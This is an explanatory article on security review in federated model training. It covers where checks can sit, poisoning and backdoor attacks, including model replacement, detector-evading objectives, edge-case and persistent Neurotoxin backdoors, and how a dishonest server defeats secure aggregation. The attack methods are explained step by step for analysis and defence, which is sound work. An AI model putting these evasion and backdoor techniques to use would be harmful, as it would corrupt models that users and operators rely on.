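# Security review in federated and distributed model training

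## How federated training works and where it can be checked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without gathering the data in one place. An operator sends each owner a copy of the model, each owner trains that copy on its own data, and the operator combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. Everything a person types can help improve a keyboard's word predictions, but the person would not want much of it on a company's servers. Hospitals and banks are interested for a similar reason, because confidentiality rules often stop them from pooling records.

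A client is any participant that trains on its own data, such as a phone or a hospital. After training, it sends the server an update, which is the difference between the model it received and the model it trained. The server, also called the aggregator, combines the clients' updates to produce the shared model, called the global model.

In federated training, the server cannot look at the training data, which would be the most obvious way to check a training run. It receives a long list of numbers from a machine it does not control, and those numbers will change a model that everyone else receives. Security review here means any inspection used to decide whether data, an update, a model or software may move to the next stage.

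### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps. The server picks some clients from those currently eligible; a phone usually has to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model, $w_t$, and a training program. Each client $k$ runs the program on its own $n_k$ examples, making many small adjustments that lower the model's error, and ends up with its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server collects the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ and averages them. Finally it adds the average to the old model:

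$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. The new global model is the old model plus the mean of the clients' updates, weighted by the number of examples each client holds. McMahan and colleagues write this step as a weighted mean of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. They call the algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg.

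Each client trains for multiple steps before sending an update because communication is the main bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary training on pooled data took 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, and in a federated system each of those steps would require a round trip between client and server. FedAvg reached the same accuracy in 2,000 rounds. This makes the process harder to review, because each update in that experiment combined about 50 local steps and the server received only their net effect.

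All clients also have to start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the averaged model performed badly if the two had started from different random values, but outperformed both if they had started from the same ones.

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Ten clients, each with the same number of examples, train a model that has two parameters. (The Gboard models discussed below have up to ten million.) In an ordinary round they send these updates:

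| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Second parameter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The mean is exactly (1.0, 0.5), so a global model at (2.0, 3.0) moves to (3.0, 3.5). Clients 1 to 9 will stay honest, but client 10 may not.

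### Honest clients that look like attackers

The ten clients agree because their data are alike, but real clients' data usually differ. Data from one phone reflect one person's habits, and data from one hospital reflect its region's patients. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, heterogeneous.

McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting a set of handwritten digits so that most of their 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. A small image network that had needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data now needed 229. But skew does not always slow training. A model of Shakespeare's text, with each speaking role as a client, reached its target in 41 rounds, against 192 when the same lines were spread evenly. They suspect that most of the progress came from a few roles with a lot of text.

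For review, speed matters less than the difficulty of telling an unusual honest update from an attack. Suppose client 10 is a hospital that treats a rare disease, and its honest update is (−0.2, 1.4). That update lies 1.5 from the mean of the other nine, which are all within 0.15 of that mean. An attacker who wanted to drag the model in that direction could send the same two numbers, and the server couldn't distinguish the two cases from the update alone. A rule that discards distant updates would stop the attacker but also exclude the only client with data on the disease. Filtering by length instead of distance hardly helps, because client 10's update has length 1.41 and the longest of the others has length 1.25.

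If the server accepts the update and weights all clients equally, the mean shifts to (0.88, 0.59). In plain FedAvg, the server has to rely on the example count $n_k$ that each client reports, because it has no access to the data. If client 10 reports 900 examples while the others report 100 each, it gets half the total weight and the mean becomes (0.40, 0.95).

Most guarantees for robust aggregation (ways of combining updates that limit the influence of a bad minority) assume that honest updates cluster tightly, according to *SpectralKrum* (2025). When each client holds only a few kinds of example, a rule based on distances may switch between honest subgroups, or mistake an attack placed in the middle for the consensus. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that attackers can hide more easily among honest updates when those updates are more spread out. Both papers propose a defence, which gives them some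 incentive to overstate the problem. But *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, reaches the same view.

### Phones, institutions and data centres

How much the server can find out about client 10 depends on the type of client. Avent and colleagues estimate that cross-device training draws on a population of a million to ten billion phones or other devices. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and at least 5% of those typically drop out midway. The server has no lasting identifier for a device, and the device may never take part again.

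*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a Japanese language model for Google's keyboard, Gboard, on the company's older system took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Each contributing device took part a little over twice on average, which is far too few times to build up a reputation for any of them.

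Cross-silo training, which takes place across institutions, involves roughly two to a hundred organisations, all known by name and present in every round. A server can therefore compare a hospital's update this week with last week's. It can also exclude the hospital. *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tells operators to issue each participant its own certificate, link that identity to the logs, and revoke the certificate if the participant leaves or is compromised. But with so few participants, each has more influence. One bad client among ten hospitals carries a tenth of the weight, while a Gboard phone carries one part in 6,500. An unusual hospital may also have no peer to be compared with.

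Institutions offer better conditions for review, but there are fewer federated systems between institutions to learn from. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and found that adoption was still limited. The interviewees discussed privacy law, unclear evaluation standards and the problem of getting the parties to trust each other. Their remedies for distrust included contracts and a central coordinator.

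Distributed training inside a data centre has a similar structure but is much easier to check. The operator owns the whole dataset, can shuffle it, and can let any machine read any part of it. A reviewer who doubts one machine's result can therefore give the same examples to another machine and compare the results. Federated training on people's text messages doesn't allow this check, because the messages are private. Training on machines rented from many owners falls somewhere in between. The data need not be private, so a rerun is possible in principle, but a machine's owner may be dishonest.

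### Edge servers

Large systems often place a layer of machines between the clients and the central server. *LIFL* (2024) describes the usual tree, in which lower-level aggregators each combine the updates of a subgroup and pass the result up until one global model remains. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's layered design, in which machines called Selectors accept or reject connections based on how many devices a round needs, and Aggregators behind them combine the updates. Selectors can be located near the devices, but they only handle admission. From here on, "edge server" means a machine that collects the updates of a nearby group of clients and can inspect them before anything goes to the central server.

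Suppose clients 1 to 5 send their updates to one edge server and clients 6 to 10 send theirs to another, with client 10 again sending (−0.2, 1.4). The second edge server receives five separate updates, and client 10's plainly stands out. If each edge server forwards only its group's mean, the central server receives (1.0, 0.5) from the first group and (0.76, 0.68) from the second. The deviation has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.3, and the central server can no longer identify which client it came from. However, the edge server can compare each client with only four others. If all five were clinics for the same rare disease, client 10 would look normal at the edge server, while the group as a whole would look unusual at the central server.

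### Where a check can sit

GovTech advises building a threat model one boundary at a time, recording what crosses each boundary, who can access it and which control protects it. Applying this method to the path from the client's data to the released model gives seven places for a check.

| Where the check sits | What a reviewer there can see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The client's data | The raw examples and their labels | What other clients hold, and so whether something odd is also wrong; whether the client trains on the data it showed |
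| The local training | The program, its settings and each step as it runs | Whether the examples are truthful |
| The outgoing update | The finished numbers, beside the data that supposedly produced them | Every other client's update |
| The edge server | One group's updates, side by side | The data behind them; the other groups |
| The central server | Every update in the round, or only group totals, or a single total, depending on the design | The data and the local training |
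| The returned model | The complete new model and its behaviour on any test the reviewer can run | Which client caused a change; behaviour on inputs nobody thinks to try |
| The software and the release | Source code, dependencies, signatures, logs, final test results | The clients' data; individual updates that the server has already discarded |

Edge review covers checks on the client or the edge server, before anything reaches the central server. Central review covers what the central server does with what it receives. Checks on the client have access to the most information but are the least reliable, because they run on a machine that belongs to the party under suspicion. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count control over local training, including its objective and settings, among the ordinary powers of a malicious participant. A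 participant with that much control can also delete a check. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Federated Learning in Practice* that, in production systems, proving to an outsider which code a phone ran is possible but difficult.

Phones that download the model during training do not use it for live predictions, so a corrupted round need not reach any user that day, which leaves time for later checks. Avent and colleagues describe manual quality checks before release, a trial on some devices while others keep the old model, and a gradual rollout that the operator can reverse. One such Gboard trial had 3.5 million devices in each arm and tracked measures including typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Such measures would reveal a model that had become generally worse, but they are poorly suited to finding a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour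 that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so millions of ordinary typists would never trigger it.

### Integrity and privacy

A model has integrity if it behaves as it would have after honest training on honest data. Privacy concerns what anyone can learn about the clients' data. Raj P V and colleagues make this distinction in their classification of threats, separating attacks that impair the model from attacks that steal information. Either property can fail without the other, since a model can carry a backdoor without leaking any data, or work exactly as intended and still reveal whose records it was trained on.

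Protecting privacy can conflict with checking updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by letting the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In the toy round with the unusual client 10, the sum is (8.8, 5.9). The server would get the same sum if all ten clients had sent (0.88, 0.59), so it cannot tell from the sum that one client was unusual. GovTech lists poisoned updates, which a client has corrupted on purpose, among the problems that secure aggregation does not solve.

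Record-keeping raises the same conflict. Google's 2019 design combines updates in memory and never stores them individually, so that an intruder in the data centre has no log to steal, but this also leaves investigators without a log after a bad release. Apple's *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that does store each device's results. The paper justifies this on the grounds that evaluation and tuning send back only small amounts of information. For full model training, it treats the larger attack surface as a more pressing concern and adds further measures.

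### What operators run

Google, Apple and Meta have each described their own federated training systems. Smiroldo, Litton and colleagues at Apple trained an app-selection model on users' devices, as described in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*. Meta's *Papaya* (2021) pairs a server in the data centre with a client program on phones. Daly, Eichner and colleagues still counted Apple and Meta among the operators of production systems in 2024, but these sources do not establish what either company runs in October 2026.

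Daly and colleagues report in a September 2026 paper that Google now trains Gboard models differently from the process described above. Phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Google then trains the models on its side inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the machine's owner. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data, and outsiders can read the same log. For the Japanese model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

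This system would not have counted as federated learning under Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition, which required that raw data never leave the client. In 2024, Google's researchers changed the definition to depend on the client's control over its data rather than where the data are stored. Two of the seven places for a reviewer to check, the local training and the outgoing update, are no longer on the phone, and a published program that anyone can inspect has replaced them. This improves on the old system, where device owners could not verify the server-side logic. The guarantee concerns privacy, though, and the log can show which program was allowed to process the uploads but not whether the text in them came from honest typing.

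## What a malicious participant or server can do

Attackers in federated training want either to make the model less accurate for everybody or to plant a backdoor. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, call the first aim untargeted poisoning and argue that it could benefit an attacker even on a small scale. A company might lower the accuracy of a rival's model from 85% to about 80%, and the rival would have no way of knowing that the model could have reached 85%. An attacker who wants a backdoor needs the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, because a visible drop would prompt someone to look.

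Some backdoors respond to a mark that the attacker adds to an input, such as a small patch of pixels. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concentrated on triggers that occur naturally in inputs. Its backdoored image model labelled green cars as birds, and its word-prediction model completed certain sentences with a brand name chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to alter inputs once such a model is in use, because any user's photo of a green car can trigger the backdoor.

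### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker with the least access controls only the examples that a client trains on. The simplest version changes the labels, so that a client trains on pictures of cats marked "dog". The attacker may not need to compromise the client itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT* (2020), the clients are network gateways that jointly train a detector of malicious traffic, and the attacker compromises only the household-style devices behind them. The devices emit small amounts of malicious traffic, the honest gateways train on it, and the detector gradually learns to pass that traffic as harmless. Because the gateways run the right program throughout, a check of which program they ran would not detect the attack.

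Data poisoning is limited because the ordinary training program still computes the update. The attacker can only cause updates that some set of examples would produce, and averaging them with other participants' updates dilutes their effect.

An attacker who controls the local training can go further and change what the program optimises. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their malicious models on a combined objective:

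$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term of the attacker's loss measures errors on both the normal task and the backdoor. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's anomaly detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. An attacker who knows the detector's check and can compute it can therefore train the model to pass. Defences need testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

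In model poisoning, the attacker controls the update itself and can send any numbers at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, list random noise and an honest update with its signs reversed among the crudest forms. Both need almost no knowledge, and robust aggregation defends against them fairly well. A broken machine could send the same updates, and researchers use the term Byzantine client for any client that may send anything, through fault or malice. Other attacks require the attacker to see the honest updates first. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider that impractical, since an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client may miss the deadline for the round.

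An attacker can create fake clients instead of compromising real ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) considers one fake client for every five genuine ones, or a sixth of the total. Some attacks of this kind need no information from genuine clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake accounts out, and argue that a provider with millions of them should fix its admission checks before deploying federated learning. Fake clients are much harder to create when the participants are hospitals with their own certificates than when they are anonymous phones.

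### Replacing the model in one round

Averaging dilutes a bad update, but an attacker can undo the dilution by multiplying. Take the ten clients again, whose honest mean is (1.0, 0.5). Client 10 wants the mean to be (−1.0, 0.5), so that the first parameter moves backwards as far as it should have moved forwards. The nine honest updates add up to (9.0, 4.5). A mean of (−1.0, 0.5) over ten clients requires a total of (−10, 5), and client 10 has to supply the difference:

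$$\Delta_{10} = 10 \times (-1.0,\ 0.5) - (9.0,\ 4.5) = (-19,\ 0.5)$$

The global model then goes from (2.0, 3.0) to (1.0, 3.5) instead of (3.0, 3.5). More generally, if $m$ equally weighted clients take part and the attacker wants the next global model to be $X$, it sends

$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The attacker normally can't see the sum of the honest updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that this hardly matters late in training. Once the model has nearly converged, the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker only has to multiply the change it wants by $m$. They called this attack model replacement.

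In their experiments, one malicious client in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate (the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants) to nearly 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. When attackers could return in later rounds, 8 clients out of 80,000 gave an average success rate of 50% in word prediction. Data poisoning needed many more clients, 400 according to the paper's introduction but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results. On images, 1% of clients using model replacement did as well as 20% using poisoned data.

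The weakness of the method is that it needs a very large update. Client 10's update of −19 has a length of about 19, while the longest honest one has a length of 1.25. In a round of 100 clients, the same shift would take an update of about −199, so the attack becomes more conspicuous as the round grows. A server that used norm clipping to shrink client 10's update to length 1.25 would get a mean of (0.78, 0.45), not far from the honest one.

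A size limit also has to cover the reported number of examples. If client 10 again claims enough examples to hold half the weight, it needs to send only (−3, 0.5) to produce the same mean of (−1.0, 0.5).

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a stronger attacker. Model replacement also depends on timing and a reasonable estimate of the multiplier. Later attacks try to work without the large update.

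### Staying inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that malicious updates can do harm while staying close to the honest ones, so a filter that removes distant updates can miss them. The attack exploits the normal variation among honest updates. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. If all clients have similar data, the attacker can get a good enough estimate by training honestly on the machines it controls. All its clients then report a value slightly to one side of the mean, close enough that some honest clients' values are further from the mean.

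In the toy round, the nine honest values of each parameter have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Shifting both parameters down by that much gives an update of (0.92, 0.42), which is closer to the honest mean than four of the nine honest updates. No rule based on distance could reject it without also rejecting those four.

One such update in ten barely moves a two-parameter model, but a real model has far more parameters, and the attacker can push all of them in a chosen direction every round. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. With a fifth of the clients corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, a server using plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy. Three robust aggregation rules lost more, between 45% and 66%. The largest loss came with Krum, which keeps only the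 update closest to its neighbours. An update designed to sit near the middle meets Krum's criterion, and once it is chosen, no honest updates dilute it.

This doesn't make plain averaging safe, since it is still vulnerable to (−19, 0.5). The experiment also used a weak network and spread the data evenly across clients, which rarely happens in real federated training.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, looked for the most harmful update that would still pass. In their Min-Max attack, the attacker starts from the honest mean and moves in a harmful direction $d$ by the largest amount $\gamma$ that satisfies

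$$\max_{k}\ \|\bar\Delta + \gamma d - \Delta_k\| \;\le\; \max_{j,k}\ \|\Delta_j - \Delta_k\|$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the honest mean, and $j$ and $k$ range over the honest clients. The malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker doesn't need to know the server's rule, because nearly every such rule treats updates far from the others as malicious. In the toy round, the two most distant honest updates are 0.28 apart. If the attacker starts from the honest mean and moves in the opposite direction to it, the furthest update it can send within the limit is about (0.87, 0.44).

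Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used attacks of this kind to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 44.5% without access to honest clients' updates, compared with 30.0% for the method of Baruch and colleagues. *FedReview* (2024) disputes that this carries over to practice, and reports that Min-Max was ineffective even against a server with no defence. It attributes the difference to earlier tests using single gradients or updates from very few training steps, and argues that in ordinary federated training the permitted shift is too small to cancel the honest clients' progress. The toy example is consistent with this, since the mean is still (0.99, 0.49) when client 10 sends (0.87, 0.44). Both attacks remain standard tests, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses them in its evaluation. They are useful for showing that a distance filter can miss malicious updates, but much less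 useful for estimating how much harm a few clients could do to a model trained by thousands.

### Targeting rare inputs

Testing a model before release can reveal a backdoor only if the test data include inputs like those the attacker targeted. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that are easy to classify but rare. In its example, the attacker trains on photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. CIFAR-10 has plenty of aeroplanes but none in that livery, so the model's test accuracy doesn't reveal the change. Honest clients don't correct it either, because they have few or no such pictures. When honest clients had half of the rare pictures with correct labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well.

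In one study, malicious clients making up 0.5 to 1% of the total were enough to plant a backdoor. Some of the attacks used only poisoned data, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found too weak for a backdoor in federated training. On the aeroplane task, data poisoning alone got past norm clipping but generally failed against Krum. Attackers who also controlled their clients' training, and kept their models within a set distance of the global one, got past every defence in the study. Krum sometimes helped these attackers by discarding the honest updates and keeping the backdoored one.

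Krum also excluded honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected any of them. It would probably also exclude the rare-disease hospital in the toy round. A stricter filter therefore makes the model worse on the unusual inputs that edge-case attackers pick, even if it keeps the attackers out.

Inspecting the finished model isn't a reliable way around this. The paper proves that deciding whether a network contains a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method can settle every case in reasonable time. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how well detectors work on the models people actually train.

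### Backdoors built to last

Most backdoors fade after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep adjusting the parameters that hold them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) shows how an attacker can make a backdoor last longer, so that a few hundred extra rounds of honest training before release are a less reliable way to remove it. In each round, a small fraction of the parameters accounts for most of the change in the model. The attacker identifies the parameters that moved most in the last round and keeps its backdoor out of them. Honest training is then less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

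The Neurotoxin paper tested its attack on next-word prediction with 8,000 simulated devices, ten in each round, and a server that clipped large updates. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below a 50% success rate within 11 rounds and was gone by round 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and had some effect for more than 170. This was the most striking case, and the paper's general claim, across ten tasks, is that Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last twice as long.

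The attacker in these tests was fairly strong. It controlled one device in ten for at least 40 rounds, a larger share than any single phone would have in a production round. Still, the result means that waiting alone is not enough to remove a backdoor, and that the wait needed depends on where in the model the backdoor sits.

### How often an attacker is present

A malicious client can act only in the rounds for which the server picks it. If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $m$ clients at random, the chance that a round contains at least one attacker is

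$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If $p$ = 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round samples $m$ = 100 clients, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Over 3,000 rounds, roughly 286 would include an attacker. Only about one round in 200 would include two or more, so attacks that need several clients to act together in the same round would rarely be possible.

The next table gives the same calculation for other shares, and for rounds as large as the 6,500 devices in Google's Japanese keyboard training.

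| Malicious share of the population | Rounds of 100 with an attacker | Average attackers per 100 | Rounds of 6,500 with an attacker | Average attackers per 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1 | 99.8% | 6.5 |
| 20% | practically all | 20 | practically all | 1,300 |

Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker, but each attacker carries less weight. On average, the attackers' share of a round equals their share of the population.

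The first two rows follow Shejwalkar and colleagues, who put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They based these figures on surveys and discussions with experts, not on a count of attackers, and other researchers dispute them. But the costs they list make large shares hard to believe. Gboard has about a billion installations, so compromising even 0.01% would take 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million at their price of $25 each. The attacks they reviewed assumed up to 25%, which would be 250 million phones.

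Most experiments on untargeted attacks have assumed that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Many also fix the number of attackers in each round instead of leaving it to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated that in a simulation with 100 clients, ten of them drawn at random per round, an attacker would have to compromise 71 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round.

This arithmetic does not apply to training between institutions, because they all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about participants' motives and how well their systems are maintained, which a particular consortium can check for itself.

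### A dishonest server

Most research on poisoning assumes an honest server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the aggregation. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that anyone able to corrupt a double-digit percentage of an app's users, such as an insider at its developer, would probably control the server too.

Whoever controls the server can change the model directly, without sending an update like (−19, 0.5). The server can collect ten honest updates, ignore them, and return a global model of (1.0, 3.5) instead of (3.0, 3.5). Client 1 can't detect this from its own update and the model it gets back, because some set of nine other updates would always produce that model. Norm clipping and robust aggregation don't prevent the change, because they run on the server. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server but doesn't stop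 the server from altering the model after learning their sum.

A dishonest edge server has the same power on a smaller scale. If it reports the mean for clients 6 to 10, its report carries half the weight, and a false group mean of (−3, 0.5) can move the overall mean to (−1.0, 0.5).

The server can also send different models to different clients. It might give one hospital a backdoored copy and the others a clean one, so that tests at the other hospitals find nothing. Sending different models can also defeat secure aggregation, as the title of a paper cited in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) indicates: *Eluding secure aggregation in federated learning via model inconsistency*. If the server gives nine clients a model built so that training leaves it unchanged, and gives client 10 the real one, the nine return zeros and the sum is client 10's private update. A server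 that can invent clients can also recover the update by subtracting the fake clients' updates from the sum. If it runs nine fake clients whose updates total (9.0, 4.5) and the protocol delivers a sum of (8.8, 5.9), client 10's update is (−0.2, 1.4).

A malicious server can send different clients different copies of the model. Clients can detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of their copies over a channel the server doesn't control. If the server sends everyone the same altered model, the fingerprints will match. Detecting that requires someone to verify the step that combines the clients' updates.

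### Real attacks

The evidence for all these client attacks comes from simulations in which the researchers run every client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their simulations on one machine. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, a book chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, presents cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. Its abstract describes a mix of documented incidents, academic research and industry reports, so some of the cases may not be attacks carried out on working systems. None of these works provides a confirmed incident that could be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

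Strong defences probably do not explain why few attacks are on record. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning, and most relied on simple averaging. Operators may have few attackers, or they may not notice the ones they have. A model that loses a few points of accuracy to an attack looks like one that simply trained poorly, and testing may never trigger a backdoor that responds only to rare inputs.

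## Checking data and models on the device

A check on the device can examine the training examples themselves and catch a bad one before it affects any model. Bobi, Inc., of San Antonio, Texas, holds a patent on a design built around such checks (US 12,093,400 B1, filed in February 2024 and granted that September). The design screens data and models on users' devices, then screens the models again at a central server. It is intended for monitoring pregnancies with data from phones and wearable sensors.

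### The Bobi patent, step by step

PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of BOBI, INC.'s Model Security in Distributed AI Training*, an automated analysis from a patent-data company, lists the steps of the main claim. The server sends its current model to a user's phone. The phone then collects near-real-time health readings, such as pulse, blood pressure, contractions and counts of the baby's kicks. A "local data security review" compares the readings with thresholds to find anomalies, which the phone filters out.

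Next, the phone applies differential privacy to the remaining readings to make a second data set. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise. The phone then trains a new local model and runs a separate security review on it. In one of the patent's diagrams, either the model then goes into a store of updates for the server or the system starts an incident response.

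When the model arrives, the server reviews it again and combines it with models from other users' phones. The server then carries out an audit, updates the central model and sends the new version to all users. The audit can include a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each.

In PatSnap's summary, the main claim applies this audit to the central model that the server sent out at the start, not the newly combined one, so it can't find a backdoor added in the current round. The full design could still catch one later, because a separate diagram shows tests and an approval gate before deployment.

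The design also lets more data leave the phone than federated training usually does. In another diagram, the phone adds its noise, and the server then reviews incoming data sets as well as models. A narrower claim requires the user's permission for this sharing.

### What the patent leaves open

The patent's claims don't specify how the system generates, updates or adapts the thresholds. PatSnap ranks this among the patent's most serious gaps because a challenger could argue that applying some threshold to sensor data is generic. The gap matters at least as much for security as it does legally.

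A filter on the phone that discards any systolic blood pressure reading above 160 would remove faulty readings, such as those from a badly fitted cuff. It would also remove some readings caused by pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that raises blood pressure, and these are among the most important cases for training the model. A personal threshold, based on each user's own history, would work better for users who differ from the average. But an attacker could push a personal threshold upwards by raising the readings slowly, which would not be possible with a fixed threshold.

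Thresholds on individual readings also miss wrong labels. An attacker could swap the recorded outcomes so that complicated pregnancies appear as healthy ones, while leaving every reading unchanged and within range.

In a narrower claim, the system reports data that fail the thresholds. In a health app, that report can be sensitive because it reveals that somebody's reading was abnormal. The privacy step comes later in the sequence, so the report would not have that protection unless the designers added noise to it too.

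The main claim, as PatSnap summarises it, sets no criterion for either review of the model. A review on the phone could usefully test the new model on recent readings that the model hadn't trained on and the server doesn't have. A sharp drop in accuracy would be a good reason to hold the model back. Having the phone measure the length of its own update is less useful, because the server can do that on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

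PatSnap's analysis mentions no measurement of how well any of these reviews work, so that evidence has to come from other research. The drawings it lists show system layouts, process flows and hardware, but no charts of results.

### The continuation

In August 2024 Bobi filed a continuation, application 18/793,517, to seek further claims on the same invention. On 5 March 2026 the examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious, in a decision reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Model Security in Distributed Model Training Applications* (2026).

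The examiner matched the main claims to a combination of three earlier patent documents. In Song's document, devices train models on sensor data and a server combines the models. Ou's applies differential privacy at several stages of federated training. Karame's describes a server-side protocol for combining clients' models, which the examiner linked to preventing model poisoning. For the claim about generating thresholds and filtering out anomalies, the examiner added a fourth document, by Mathews, in which a detector flags a device when a measured difference exceeds a threshold.

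The rejection was non-final, so Bobi could answer with arguments or narrower claims. It has some basis for an argument, because the sensors in the passages quoted from Song watch a system for abnormal behaviour, which is not obviously the same as screening training data for poison. The rejection was still the latest step when Prosecution Insights updated its page on 19 April 2026. The same examiner has granted 485 of 623 resolved applications, so a first rejection is weak evidence about the final outcome. The rejection also leaves the granted patent in force, and obviousness has no bearing on whether the design would stop an attack.

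### Filtering unsuitable examples

Wang, in *A study about the performance of federated learning under out-of-distribution data groups*, measured a filter that runs on the client before training. The problem was irrelevant data, such as personal photos mixed in with medical images. Each client receives a small image classifier, trained in advance on suitable pictures, and uses it to score every example $x$:

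$$s(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to category $c$. The client keeps an example only if the highest probability is at least 0.7, on the assumption that this probability will be low for pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Five clients each held 22,000 images, a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. The model was supposed to learn only the photographs. A filter identified 80% of the digits, and the shared model reached 91.15% accuracy on photographs with the filter, compared with 85% without it. Training took 423 seconds with the filter, over 100 seconds less than without it.

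Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.5 cut detection to 60%, while raising it to 0.9 cut accuracy to 85%, no better than with no filter.

Even at 0.7, the filter seems to have discarded a lot of good data. Wang reports that one client kept 7,189 of its 22,000 images. That total matches an even split of the standard training sets, which contain 50,000 photographs and 60,000 digits and would give each client 10,000 photographs and 12,000 digits. If the data was split this way, the client discarded at least 2,811 photographs. If the filter also failed to remove a fifth of the digits, in line with the 80% detection rate, the client kept 2,400 digits and fewer than half of its photographs.

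This was a small test with a single random seed and no attacker. Digits are also easy to tell apart from photographs. The score uses only the picture, so a clear photograph of a cat labeled "dog" would pass.

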